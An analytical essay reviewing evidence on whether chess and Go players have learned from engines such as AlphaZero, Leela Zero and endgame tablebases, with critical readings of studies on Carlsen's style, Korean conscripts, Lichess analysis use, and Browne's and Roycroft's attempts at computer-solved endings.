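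As in Go, AlphaZero's first chess games came with hardly any explanation. Then in January 2019 Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book based on many more games and on experiments that DeepMind ran at their request. They sorted AlphaZero's play into themes a person could remember, such as piece activity and advancing the rook's pawn. Chess players could therefore learn from human explanations of the engine's play as well as from its moves.

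Players usually castle early, which puts the king behind a row of pawns near a corner. A rook's pawn is a pawn on the edge of the board. Players traditionally advanced one against an enemy king to exchange it and open a line for the rook. AlphaZero often advanced it to within two squares of the far edge and left it there. A white pawn on that square, h6, covers g7, the square directly in front of Black's castled king, and the king may be short of room for the rest of the game.

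Carlsen chose an opening line that AlphaZero favoured when he played White against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov at Stavanger in June 2019. On move 11 Mamedyarov's queen captured a pawn on the far side of the board from the kings. Carlsen did not try to win it back. He pushed his rook's pawn to h6 on moves 13, 14 and 15, which forced Mamedyarov's bishop to retreat from g7 into the corner. Carlsen then advanced a central pawn to e5.

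Black is a pawn ahead and White has no immediate threat. But Black's king can't move, because its own rook, bishop and pawns occupy four of the five squares around it and White's pawn on h6 covers the fifth. The bishop in the corner can hardly move either, since White's pawns guard every square it can reach. It is useful only for protecting g7, where White's queen might otherwise give mate. Black would like to free himself by pushing the pawn in front of his rook to attack White's pawn on e5, but this opens a diagonal to his king, and a check along it is often deadly. Meanwhile, White has time to bring up another pawn.

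Nielsen considers Black strategically lost here. But Mamedyarov drew in 46 moves, so either Nielsen's verdict is too strong or Carlsen went wrong later. Carlsen had a model to follow. In a test game for *Game Changer*, from the same family of openings, AlphaZero had advanced its rook's pawn to h6 and won even without queens on the board.

### A change of style that accuracy doesn't detect

In the month of the Mamedyarov game, Carlsen told reporters that he had become "a very different player in terms of style" and named AlphaZero as an influence. From July 2018 to October 2020 he played 125 top-level games without losing. Yet *Computers and chess masters* reports that his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than at his peak in 2012–13. The top twenty as a group also did not improve when engines with neural networks arrived. Their accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because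 of shorter thinking times or tournaments played from home during the pandemic.

This is partly because chess players had less left to learn. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was rated about 2000 and the top human near 4000. Programs of AlphaZero's generation passed 5000. In chess, the older engines were already much stronger than any human, and the researchers estimate that the new ones added fewer than 30 rating points.

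I think the other part is that accuracy doesn't distinguish between moves an engine rates equally. Two months before Stavanger, Carlsen and Mamedyarov met at Shamkir, and this time Mamedyarov had a rook's pawn well up the board. He used it in the traditional way, to build pressure on the rook's line. Nielsen believes AlphaZero would have pushed it one square further and left it there. Stockfish rates that move poorly at first but then evaluates the position as exactly level, as it does after several other moves. A player who learned to prefer the AlphaZero move would therefore have changed his style without improving his measured accuracy.

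Another of Carlsen's games that year has the same feature. *Game Changer* reports that AlphaZero likes its king to have free squares around it. Against Levon Aronian in Zagreb, Carlsen castled on the open side of the board, although everyone before him in that position had chosen the sheltered side. His king had four squares available, while Aronian's had two. Nielsen calls the move interesting and says it leads to a more complex battle, but that it would be bold to call it better. The game was drawn.

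Such moves can still win games if they give the opponent harder problems. Later in 2019 Carlsen played an opening against Maxim Matlakov that AlphaZero had used against Stockfish, sacrificing pawns for the initiative. Nielsen judged that at the critical point Carlsen had the right plan but chose the wrong move to carry it out, which left Black objectively fine. Matlakov was short of time, made a natural-looking mistake and lost. The game suggests that Carlsen's understanding was real but partial, since he grasped the general idea but couldn't execute it as AlphaZero would. The game is weaker evidence than an unseen test position, because Nielsen and his team had helped prepare Carlsen's openings.

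The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta tried to establish the influence more formally. Their paper, whose summary is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), treats AlphaZero's appearance as an outside shock and looks for its ideas in the play of the world's best. They conclude that at least one player, Magnus Carlsen, who has the highest rating in history, learned and adopted new ideas from it, but say only that others "may have also done the same". Even for Carlsen, the timing leaves room for other influences, and he also credited the young grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

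The blogger at Marginal Revolution accepts that the rook's pawn advance was a real discovery but thinks AlphaZero had only a small effect on the quality of play. He ranks that effect well below the internet's role in finding more good players, and below ordinary endgame study with older engines. He gives no measurements for that ranking, though the flat accuracy figures support his view. He also points out that Carlsen's later opponents did not beat him with AlphaZero's surprise moves. That argument seems weaker to me, because ideas that rivals have also learned give nobody an advantage, however good they are.

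### Opening choice

The accuracy records provide little evidence on whether elite openings have narrowed, because the largest study discards the first ten moves. *Computers and chess masters* cites work by Lappo and colleagues, who found that familiarity, reputation and a player's own past success all influence the moves masters choose. If so, an engine's recommendation is one more reason to play an opening, alongside several older ones. A master may keep an inferior line because he knows it well, or take up a sound one because a champion won with it.

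Google DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero found common human openings on its own. Marginal Revolution lists renewed respect for the Queen's Gambit, a favourite of the early twentieth century, among the main lessons of AlphaZero's play. As Black, AlphaZero tended to play the Berlin, a very solid defence. Nielsen finds this hard to reconcile with its reputation for aggression, and suggests that the first ten published games did much to create that reputation. He thinks AlphaZero most likely chose the Berlin simply because it is a good defence.

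Engines also give players a reason to avoid the engine's first choice. Anbarci and Ismail point out that an opponent may have memorised the best reply to it, and the game will then probably end in a draw. A slightly worse move that the opponent hasn't prepared for can be a better way to play for a win. This would tend to keep openings varied. It would also hold accuracy down, because leaving the engine's line loses a few hundredths of a pawn. Such choices could explain some of the levelling-off since the early 2010s, although nobody could tell from the moves alone which inaccuracies were deliberate.

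About 38% of title matches since 2000 have ended in a tie, compared with 11% before. The increase could come from players preparing the same few safe openings, from fewer mistakes in all openings, or from shorter matches.

### Keeping the tension

Engines also differ from grandmasters in how long they leave a fight unresolved. To study this, Cerioli and colleagues measured the tension in a position by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of connections, a method other researchers later used on Go. They link two pieces if one can capture the other, or could recapture if the other were taken, and they link each piece to the empty squares it guards. Three pieces connected in a chain give a tension of about 1.4, which rises to 2 if the two end pieces are also linked to form a loop. In a position full of such loops, a single capture can upset the rest of the position.

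Researchers compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 games between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's methods. In both sets, tension builds over the first fifteen moves, stays high until about move 30 and then falls, but it falls faster in the human games. People exchange pieces sooner, and they tend to simplify once they run out of opening theory and have to calculate for themselves.

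The comparison is slightly uneven because the grandmaster games in the main analysis appear to be fast ones, while the engines had two hours each. People sustain somewhat more tension in slow games, but still less than engines do, according to an appendix. The paper is also inconsistent about peak tension, which is higher for humans than for engines in the main text but lower in the appendix. The finding that engines sustain tension for longer is therefore safer than any claim about the peak.

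The lower tension in grandmasters' games doesn't mean that they have failed to learn from engines. Simulated games with random moves had more tension than either set of real games, so tension is not good in itself. Among human players online, total tension over a game rises with rating, almost in a straight line from 1000 to 2700, probably because stronger players can cope with more of it. A grandmaster who kept as much tension as Stockfish without its ability to calculate might just make more blunders. He could understand the engine's approach, agree that it is best for an engine, and still be right to exchange pieces. The study also doesn't compare grandmasters from before and after AlphaZero, so it can't show whether they have been moving in the engines' direction, as Go professionals have.

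### Evaluations that people can't use

A similar problem affects the engine's scores. An advantage of half a pawn may depend on a sequence of moves that no person would find. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to measure how often this happens. He assumes that a player's chance of finding the best move depends on $\Delta$, the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best:

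$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

Here $\Delta_0$ represents the player's skill. Barthelemy sets it at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. He multiplies these chances over the next eight half-moves, since a player also has to foresee the opponent's replies, and converts the result $P$ into an entropy, $S = -\log_2 P$. Higher entropy means the line is harder to find. If the gap is 20 centipawns at every step, an expert finds each move with probability 0.88 and the whole line with probability 0.36, for an entropy of about 1.5 bits. For a beginner, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.008, and the entropy is 6.9 bits. Barthelemy takes 4 bits as roughly the limit of what people can manage.

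He applied this to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Beginners and intermediate players would exceed the limit in most positions. Experts would exceed it mainly in nearly level positions, but about 64% of the positions were within one pawn of level. He concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, and that the display should show how hard the moves are to find.

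The suggestion is sensible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. No beginners took part, and the three skill levels are three values of $\Delta_0$ applied to the same elite games. The formula can also misjudge difficulty. If the two best moves are equally good at every step, the entropy reaches its maximum of 8 bits, yet a player could choose either one each time and lose nothing. Such ties are common in level positions, where the experts appear to struggle. A startling sacrifice that is the only good move counts as easy, because the gap to the second-best move is large. Matlakov's game illustrates Barthelemy's point better. The engine rated his position as fine, but he had little time left and failed to find the moves that would have kept it so.

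## Comparisons of players with and without access to machine analysis

Shin and colleagues found, in records going back to 1950, that professional Go players' moves improved abruptly after 2016, but the trend alone does not establish that engines caused the improvement. Comparing players who had engines with similar players who did not provides stronger evidence of causation.

Suppose that players with an engine cut their average win-rate loss from 2.5 points a move to 2.1 over two years, while players without one go from 2.6 to 2.5. A before-and-after comparison would credit the engine with 0.4 points. But the second group improved by 0.1 without it, so the first group would probably have gained that much anyway, which leaves 0.3 for the engine. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

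$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{access}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no access}}$$

The two groups can start at different levels, because the calculation compares each with its own past. But it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without engines. That is easier to believe if something outside the players' control decided who had access. If the keenest players get engines first, the calculation counts improvement due to their keenness as an effect of the engine.

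### Korean professionals in military service

South Korean men, including Go professionals, must spend 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Conscripted professionals can enter a tournament at most once a month, and they have neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. For their 2020 study, Shin and colleagues obtained the players' official service records. Their group without access consisted of players who were serving when engines became available and went without them for at least six months.

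The study covered 357 Korean professionals and 1.36 million moves, from January 2014 to March 2020. From March 2016 professionals could study AlphaGo's moves, and from October 2017, with Leela Zero, they could have an engine analyse any position. For professionals as a whole, win-rate loss fell by a barely noticeable amount in the AlphaGo period and markedly once Leela Zero was out. To isolate the effect of access, the researchers fitted

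$$\Delta_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \beta\,(\text{Access}_i \times \text{After}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $\Delta_{it}$ is the average win-rate loss of player $i$ in month $t$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\tau_t$ are again the player and time effects. The difference-in-differences estimate is $\beta$, and a negative value means that access reduced players' losses.

| Months counted as "after" | Effect of access, in points per move | Standard error |
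|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 (AlphaGo's moves only) | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 (engines with analysis) | −0.278 | 0.094 |
| March 2016 to March 2020 (both together) | −0.157 | 0.099 |

The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so only the effect after October 2017 is clearly different from zero. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), the peer-reviewed version, specifies that the averages cover each player's own first fifty moves. The measured improvement therefore extends to about the hundredth stone of the game, later than the wording of the 2020 paper suggested. Over fifty moves, an improvement of 0.278 points a move adds up to about 14 points of win rate.

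The 2021 version also plots the two groups month by month. Players with access show statistically significant improvement in most months after Leela Zero's release, while conscripts show it only in April 2018. But conscripts play so rarely that their monthly averages would seldom reach significance even if they were improving. Their roughly flat trend line is better evidence that they did not improve.

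Military service itself might have held the conscripts back. The researchers therefore compared players who served in 2015, before superhuman engines existed, with players who did not serve. The difference was 0.081 points, with a standard error of 0.090, and they concluded that access to engines explains the main result. The check is too imprecise to settle this. With a margin of error of about 0.18 points either way, service could account for a third or more of the 0.278 without being detected.

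Conscripts were away from their colleagues as well as from engines. Those colleagues were learning from engines and sharing what they found, so the comparison may partly measure the effect of leaving a fast-improving profession. Men also have some choice about when to enlist, and if players whose careers had stalled went first, they might have fallen behind anyway. The measured effect could also be too small, because conscripts get short leave every other month and some may have spent it using an engine.

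### Did players need to see the analysis?

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned little from watching AlphaGo's moves, but did learn from engines once they could observe the machine's reasoning. The table supports this less firmly than it might seem to from one estimate being significant and the other not. The range for the AlphaGo period runs from about −0.34 to +0.19, which includes the −0.278 found later. The two estimates differ by 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.16 if they are independent. The standard error is probably smaller, because both estimates use the months before AlphaGo, but it isn't clear that access made a bigger difference after October 2017 than before it.

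Even if it did, players gained several things at once that October. Until then they had about 120 AlphaGo games to study: five against Lee Sedol, 64 against other top players, and fifty against itself, which came out only in May 2017, five months before Leela Zero. Few of these games would have reached the positions that were giving a particular professional trouble. With Leela Zero she could set up a position from yesterday's defeat, try the move she had wanted to play and see how the program answered. She could also play practice games against a stronger opponent whenever she liked. Both would have helped her even if the program had displayed no win rates. She had also had nineteen months since the Lee Sedol match to think about AlphaGo's ideas.

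Early chess computers can help separate these explanations, because they showed the user one move and nothing else. They became widely available in Western countries from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could not get them until the late 1980s. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay in *Training with AI* to compare players with and without access. In their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they write that the study covered more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games, and that access significantly improved performance.

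Gaessler and Piezunka attribute the gain to practice. Good human sparring partners are scarce, and a computer can stand in for one, though imperfectly. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports that only players weaker than the computers benefited. The paper also says that computers are imperfect substitutes because they do not make mistakes as people do, and so give no practice in punishing human ones. This can't be literally true, since the chess computers of the 1980s lost to masters, but their mistakes may well have been different from human ones.

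So players can improve with a machine that shows only its moves, provided they can play against it and it is stronger than they are. Professionals in 2016 may have needed AlphaGo itself, which DeepMind never released, rather than a view of its reasoning. The analogy is loose, however, because a club player who needs more games has different problems from a professional puzzled by a move that contradicts her training.

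In the chess comparison, Soviet players gained access to computers just as their political system was breaking up, when they could travel and emigrate more freely and could rely less on state support for chess. Any of these changes could have affected their results. On the other hand, comparing players by country counts every Westerner as having access, which would make the measured effect too small because many never bought a machine. The first commercial one cost $200 in 1977, about $1,000 in today's money.

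### Younger and older Go professionals

In a 2025 paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 moves from 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019 by 1,241 professionals from all the main Go-playing countries. They looked mainly at the first thirty moves of each game. They dated access to machine analysis from February 2017, when an update made Leela, the forerunner of Leela Zero, stronger than the best humans. If they are right, professionals could already consult an engine during the last eight months of what Shin and colleagues treat as the AlphaGo-only period.

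Before the update, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points a move in these openings. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, an improvement of about 30%. A second model allows the gain to grow. With quarters numbered from the start of 2015, the gain over the slow earlier trend in quarter $t$ is

$$-1.007 + 0.116\,t$$

This gives 0.15 points in spring 2017 (quarter 10), 0.39 at the end of 2017, when Leela Zero had just appeared, and 1.31 at the end of 2019. Bilalić and his co-authors attribute a gain of about two points to this group's data, which is more than the published paper claims. Professionals therefore seem to have absorbed engine play over nearly three years rather than in one jump. However, the model assumes a straight line, so it can't show whether they sped up when Leela Zero came out.

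All of these figures are before-and-after comparisons. Every professional in the sample could get an engine, and nobody recorded who used one. Choi and colleagues therefore compared players under 27, the median age, with older players, assuming that younger players took up engines more readily. The younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more, depending on the controls, although the two groups had followed parallel trends before the release. When the researchers used three age groups, the youngest gained most and the oldest least.

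They regard this difference as a lower bound on the effect of engines, since older players used them too. That holds only if age affected improvement solely through engine use. Younger players may also have more time to study, or learn faster from any new source. The difference also accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Younger players supply about 62% of the observations, so an average gain of 0.756 and a difference of 0.20 imply gains of about 0.83 points for the young and 0.63 for the old. Most of the gain was common to both groups, and the evidence that engines caused that shared gain is still its timing.

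The other comparison was between countries. Players in China and Korea improved significantly more than players in Japan, where no AlphaGo match took place and where, according to an expert the researchers interviewed, people regard Go as an art form. To show that exposure differed, the researchers cite Google searches for AlphaGo, which scored 100 in China, 92 in South Korea and 4 in Japan. These scores are a poor guide to what professionals had on their computers, particularly in China, where the government blocks Google. The difference may be real, but Japanese professionals could have improved less for other reasons. The abstract of Choi and colleagues' October 2023 draft gave the national difference as a main finding, but in the published version it is one of several robustness checks.

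Choi and colleagues also tested whether practice alone could explain the gains. Professionals could play against Crazy Stone, a program released in 2015, but their moves did not improve. However, Crazy Stone was far weaker than the best humans, so it is unlikely to have given professionals useful practice. Practice against a strong program may still have helped.

### What the younger players learned

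After the release, the share of opening moves that matched the engine's first choice also rose by 3.1 percentage points more for younger professionals than for older ones. Each player makes fifteen of the first thirty moves, so this is roughly one extra match every two games. The difference was 2.5 points for the engine's top three choices and 1.8 for its top five. The researchers infer that players learn the best move rather than the near-best ones. That may be so, but players already chose one of the top five more often than they chose the top one, so that figure had less room to rise.

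The gains also depended on the opponent, and were greatest when two younger players met and smallest between two older ones. Choi and colleagues take this as further evidence of learning from engines, because an opponent who has studied with an engine will lead the game into positions like those the engine shows. Memorised preparation would also be expected to produce this pattern, since it is most useful when the other player follows the same lines. A player who understood the ideas behind the moves should lose less of her advantage when an older opponent leaves those lines.

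Most of the younger players' extra improvement came early in the game. It averaged 0.203 points a move over the first thirty moves and 0.050 over the first 180. Since each player makes half the moves, the totals are about 3.0 and 4.5 points per player, so about two-thirds of the gain came in the first thirty moves. The researchers suggest that engines help most where uncertainty is greatest, because players used to rely on convention in openings they couldn't calculate. Middle games are also hard to calculate, but openings recur, so a player can reuse what she looked up.

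Opening moves that lost ten points or more also became about a third less frequent, falling from roughly 0.16 to 0.11 per player per game, and the worst mistake in each opening became about a fifth smaller. A professional may find it easier to learn from an engine that a habitual move is bad than to learn why the engine's top-ranked move is good. She can then drop the bad move and use her own judgement to choose another.

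The study also provides some evidence, missing from the long-run records, on whether opening moves that an engine rates highly help people beat other people. Players whose first thirty moves were rated higher by the engine won more often. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% in the next three years. After controlling for other differences, their chances of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about 19% of that increase. The rest could have come from better play later in the game or from the older group getting older.

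Professionals at every level improved. The top tenth cut their losses by up to 44.8%, and the weakest players by up to 49.3%, so the gap between them narrowed.

### Lichess players who choose whether to look

Professionals who ignored engines would soon have lost to those who used them, but on Lichess, where anyone can have Stockfish analyse a finished game for free, most people don't. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) investigated who uses the feature and whether they improve. Lichess shows whether a game has been analysed but not who requested the analysis, so they used games between people and bots (programs that play openly on the site), where the request almost certainly came from the human player. Their data cover up to fifty such games for each of 52,251 people, a total of 403,010 games, with each player's accuracy scored out of 100.

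Only 29% of these players had a game analysed. They asked for analysis after about 11% of their defeats and 21% of their other games, and stronger players were more willing to analyse a defeat. A player who mostly checks her wins will find that the engine rates many of her moves well. If she comes to think well of the engine, her opinion is based mostly on games where its ratings were less likely to contradict her own judgement.

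In the uncorrected data, the number of games a player had analysed was unrelated to her later accuracy, because two opposite associations cancelled out. Each analysed defeat was associated with accuracy 0.05 points higher, and each analysed win with accuracy 0.05 points lower. Both associations are tiny compared with the variation in accuracy from game to game, which is typically more than six points. In a smaller sample of games against people, each analysed defeat was associated with a gain of 0.15 points, so whatever these players learned was not limited to beating bots.

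But the people who study their defeats may be the ones who would improve anyway. Riedl and Bogert tried to remove this self-selection in two steps:

1. They predicted whether a player would ask for analysis, using facts that ought to affect her access to the feature but not her strength. They also modelled whether she would lose.
2. They took the part of her behaviour that these predictions left unexplained as a stand-in for motivation and effort, and added it to the equation for accuracy.

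After this correction both associations fell to zero. They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much by other means.

That conclusion depends on two doubtful predictors. The first is whether the player had ever used the analysis before, which is meant to show whether she knew it existed. But a keen player is likely to discover the feature sooner, so this predictor isn't independent of motivation, as it is supposed to be. The second is how many games other people analysed that day, which is meant to detect server outages but is only weakly related to what the player herself did. Elsewhere in the paper, the same method produces a corrected estimate of whether people avoid analysing their defeats. Its standard error is nine times as large as the estimate, yet Riedl and Bogert report it as statistically significant. They show that self-selection is present, but they haven't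 established that the analysis is useless.

These players could see an evaluation of every move and the better alternative, from an engine far stronger than any human, but the average user did not measurably improve. Seeing an engine's analysis may be necessary for some kinds of learning, but it doesn't seem to be enough. The fifty games against bots took people 53 days on average, which is too short to judge what years of study would do.

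Riedl and Bogert also argue that access to engines widens the gap between strong and weak players. They estimate that each analysed game was associated with a gain of 0.037 points for the stronger half and 0.021 for the weaker half. Unlike the corrected estimates, these include the effects of motivation. If motivated players would have improved just as much without the engine, the engine did not widen the gap. The researchers reply that engine use currently widens the gap, whatever the underlying cause, but they leave open whether players would have studied another way without engines. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that free access did not close the gap.

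### Testing whether engines narrow the openings

Players copied each other long before they copied engines, so engines may not be the reason openings become more alike in game records. To look for a more direct link between machine analysis and opening variety, Riedl and Bogert classified openings by the standard codes of the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings* and measured variety with an index that is higher when games are spread more evenly over the codes. When they grouped players by how many games each player had analysed, variety fell as the number rose, with a correlation of −0.59.

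The correlation is across groups of players rather than individuals, so it doesn't show that a player's engine use predicts the variety of her own openings as strongly. Few people analyse forty games, so the group that does is small, and a small group is likely to have fewer favourite openings than a large one. In another part of the study the researchers corrected for the number of games by drawing equal samples, but they describe no such correction here. Self-selection is again a problem, because serious players tend both to use engines and to specialise.

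The researchers tested for causation using the 42 major updates that Lichess released between November 2020 and June 2023. They classed the 24 updates whose release notes contained the word "analysis" as related to the engine's analysis, and the other 18 as unrelated. For each update, they compared the variety of openings played across the site in the 15 days before and the 15 days after. Few users know when an update is coming, so a sudden change at that date is unlikely to come from people altering their habits in advance. They repeated the comparison for 100 random dates.

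| Event | Change in variety, 15 days either side | Change in variety, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| Updates related to analysis | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Unrelated updates | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Random dates | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The units are standard deviations of the daily index. The changes for both kinds of update were significant, though the fall of 0.14 only just so (p = 0.043), while the changes at random dates were not. Riedl and Bogert conclude that engine feedback makes openings less varied.

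This is better evidence than the correlation, but the researchers don't show that more people used the engine after the 24 updates. A release note can mention analysis just because a programmer fixed a bug or moved a button. Without a rise in use, it is hard to see why openings would change within two weeks. The openings would also have to change a good deal, since even people who use the feature analyse only a minority of their games.

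The unrelated updates are also a problem because they increased variety by more than the analysis updates reduced it over the shorter period. The researchers suggest that new puzzles and training tools gave people broader skills. This is possible, but they offer the explanation after seeing the result, and it is equally natural to suspect that something else was moving the index. The updates came about every 22 days on average, so many days counted as both "after" one update and "before" the next. The larger estimate comes from the window of 30 days on either side, where this overlap is greater.

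The effect on individual players is small. People who had analysed more games were more likely to repeat an opening from one of their last five games, and the tendency was stronger among better players. By the paper's estimate, doubling the number of analysed games raises the odds of a repeat by about 3%. Repetition needn't hurt players, since they may learn more from playing ten games in one opening than from spreading them across ten openings.

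Variety may also fall because people stop playing bad openings. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge this, but think it can't be the whole explanation because the decline is concentrated among players who use the engine. Those players are also the ones who would have found out which openings were bad, so this pattern is weak evidence of another cause.

### Who learned, how fast, and with what loss of variety

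The studies appear to disagree about who gains. Weaker professionals gained slightly more in Go, only players weaker than the machine gained from early chess computers, and on Lichess the stronger half seemed to gain more. The strength of the machine explains part of the pattern. Players who could beat the early chess computers had nothing to learn from them, and Crazy Stone was no use to Go professionals, while Leela helped even the best. But Stockfish is stronger than everyone on Lichess, so effort probably matters more there. Professionals study because their income depends on it, so when all of them have the same engine, those with more mistakes to remove can gain more. Free access to an engine does not reduce the much larger differences in how much time and attention casual players give to study.

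Even professionals learned slowly. In Choi and colleagues' model, their gain in the first few months was about a ninth of their gain by the end of 2019. A study of professionals that lasted only as long as the average Lichess player's fifty games might therefore have found almost no improvement. For the same reason, the brief AlphaGo-only period is a weak test of what people can learn from moves alone.

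The loss of variety is the least certain of the three. In Go, a separate study by Choi and colleagues found that professionals concentrated on fewer opening patterns, but it had no comparison group without engines, and the Lichess updates are an uncertain substitute for one. The Korean conscripts could provide a better test. If engines narrowed the openings, players who entered the military before Leela Zero appeared should have kept playing the older, more varied openings during their service while their colleagues converged on fewer, and should have narrowed theirs after discharge.

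## Tests of whether players can be taught machine strategies

In those comparisons, players learned from engines in their own way, and researchers measured the results afterwards. A more direct test is to have strong players study a method that a machine has found, then see how well they can use it. The earliest attempts used chess endings with four or five pieces, because computers had solved these completely.

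The solution is a tablebase, a database with the exact result and best move for every position with a given set of pieces. A computer builds it backwards, starting from all the positions where the game is already decided. It finds the positions from which a player can reach one of these in a single move, then those where the opponent can't avoid moving into one of the positions just found, and repeats until it finds no more. Each winning position gets a depth, the number of moves the winner needs if both sides play perfectly. Depth is exact, unlike an engine's win rate, which is an estimate.

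### Queen against rook

In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the ending of king and queen against king and rook and loaded it into his chess machine Belle. The ending has about four million positions, and the player with the queen wins from nearly all of them, in 31 moves at most. A game is drawn if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so that player has fifty moves to give mate or win the rook. Chess books treated the ending as an easy win.

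At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, agreed to demonstrate the win against Thompson's database, but they failed repeatedly. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. Nobody, including Thompson, could tell them, because the database contained four million moves without the ideas behind them. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, quotes at length from an account written that year by Donald Michie, a British researcher in artificial intelligence.

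Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, then tried it over two games. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* reports that top players said "But that is quite easy" before failing, and gives Browne as a prominent example. It dates these attempts to the early 1980s. That must be too late for Browne's match, because the Chessprogramming wiki links the match to a magazine article reprinted from January 1979. Other accounts date the match to 1977 or 1978.

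He had two hours for his moves and started from one of the hardest positions, 31 moves from a win. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, later checked both games against the database. He measured each mistake by how many moves it added to the win. Since Belle always defended perfectly,

$$\text{moves needed} = 31 + \text{moves lost through mistakes}$$

and Browne could afford to lose 19.

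| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Moves played | 45 | 50 |
| Mistakes | 12 | 12 |
| Moves lost through mistakes | 23 | 19 |
| Average lost per move | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Result | draw | win |

In the first game Browne had wasted 20 moves by move 33, so he could no longer win in time. He played on to move 45 and conceded the draw with nine moves left. After a week of what Jansen calls "intensive preparation", he tried again from virtually the same position, turned round on the board. This time he wasted 19 moves and won on the last move allowed.

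Jansen doubts that Browne had learned much. Browne made as many mistakes as before, and the two games follow a similar course until move 31. Jansen thinks he was perhaps a little lucky to reach a repeating pattern that led straight to the win. DavidMMIX's notes on both games, *Browne v Belle*, identify the pattern as a repeated zugzwang over the last sixteen moves. In a zugzwang, a player would be safe if he could pass, but any move damages his position. If those sixteen moves were all perfect, Browne had used up his entire allowance for error by move 34.

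Browne's finish may have been more than luck. Jansen looked informally at how people play this ending and found that they check often, restrict the rook and set up short threats, but hardly ever make the quiet moves that produce a zugzwang. Players therefore don't fall into Browne's winning pattern by habit, and his week of study may have taught it to him, though two games are too few to tell. If it did, he had learned one stretch of the ending well and the rest hardly at all.

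### How an ending can look easy for a century

Masters had good reason to call the queen-against-rook ending easy, because they kept winning it. Jansen took 24 games between masters that had reached it, from a collection of about 100,000, and the side with the queen won every time. He found that the players with the queen had gone wrong on 79 of 245 moves, delaying the win by an average of 0.72 moves per turn. The players with the rook had defended even worse, hastening their loss by an average of 0.83 moves per turn, so the side with the queen won slightly faster than it would have if both sides had played perfectly.

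A player who loses an average of 0.72 moves per move gets only 0.28 of a move closer to winning each turn against a perfect defender, or 14 moves closer in fifty. The average master could therefore expect to win only from positions up to 14 moves deep, while the hardest are 31 moves deep. Nobody could have discovered this from human games, because both players had the same gaps in knowledge. Jansen found that the analysis in two books was also badly flawed for positions ten or more moves deep, though mostly correct for shallower ones.

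The masters in Jansen's sample also stalled between about 15 and 7 moves from the win. There they lost at least a full move for each one they made, so on average they got no closer. Nearer the win they could calculate everything, and further away they had plenty of good moves to choose from. In between, the win was too far off to calculate and their rules of thumb were unreliable. A rule such as "give check" helps at some distances from the win and hurts at others, and the player can't tell how far away the win is.

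Jansen also ran trials in which seven people, from club players to an International Master, played the side with the queen against programs that had the database. Some of the programs occasionally chose a slightly worse move that he expected people to find harder. The human players won only two of 36 games, though many sessions were short. ChipTest, a chess computer that had no database and looked nine half-moves ahead, won six out of seven. So a player who could calculate as well as ChipTest could win without any special theory of the ending.

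One of the seven, the International Master, played eight games, studied the ending, and then played nine more. Jansen's figures for each game work out to an average loss of 1.13 moves per move before he studied and 0.96 afterwards. A player needs to be below 1 to make any progress against perfect defence, so he was slowly losing ground before studying and barely making progress afterwards. Much of the improvement comes from a single game, which he won with only one slip. Without it, his later average is 1.03. The comparison is rough because the starting positions and programs varied between games, but like Browne's case, it suggests that studying this ending helps a little.

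### Roycroft and the two bishops

John Roycroft had a better chance than either of them. Michie called him the world's foremost endgame scholar. He edited the specialist magazine *EG*, had advised Thompson on the databases, and could consult them for as long as he liked. He studied the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight. According to theory, the side with the knight could draw by setting up a defensive formation named after the analysts Kling and Horwitz. Players sometimes won with the bishops, and Keene says in *Brace of bishops* that he did so at Alicante in 1975, at the end of a 17-hour game. One such win doesn't refute the theory, because the defender may have made a mistake.

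Thompson's database showed that the bishops win even against the Kling and Horwitz formation, and Roycroft published the result in *EG* in 1983. He then tried to learn how to win the ending. He divided one of the database's wins into five phases and described each one, and his magazine began printing detailed accounts of the method. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that when researchers tested his play, he could not master the whole ending but had "achieved at least partial mastery".

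That verdict doesn't make clear how much of the ending he could play. Still, this was close to an ideal case for learning from a machine, because the learner was a leading expert with good reason to persist and the source was never wrong. He came away with a description in words and some ability to act on it, so he was doing more than deferring to the machine. He knew what each phase was for, but he couldn't always work out the next move from that.

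Michie and his co-author Jean Hayes-Michie moved on to an ending they thought even harder, queen against two bishops, where Thompson's database had also contradicted the books. They sent thirteen grandmasters a perfectly played 71-move win and asked them to divide it into phases or describe any features they noticed. As a guide, they enclosed Roycroft's five phases for the other ending. Three grandmasters replied, and all asked that their comments not be made public.

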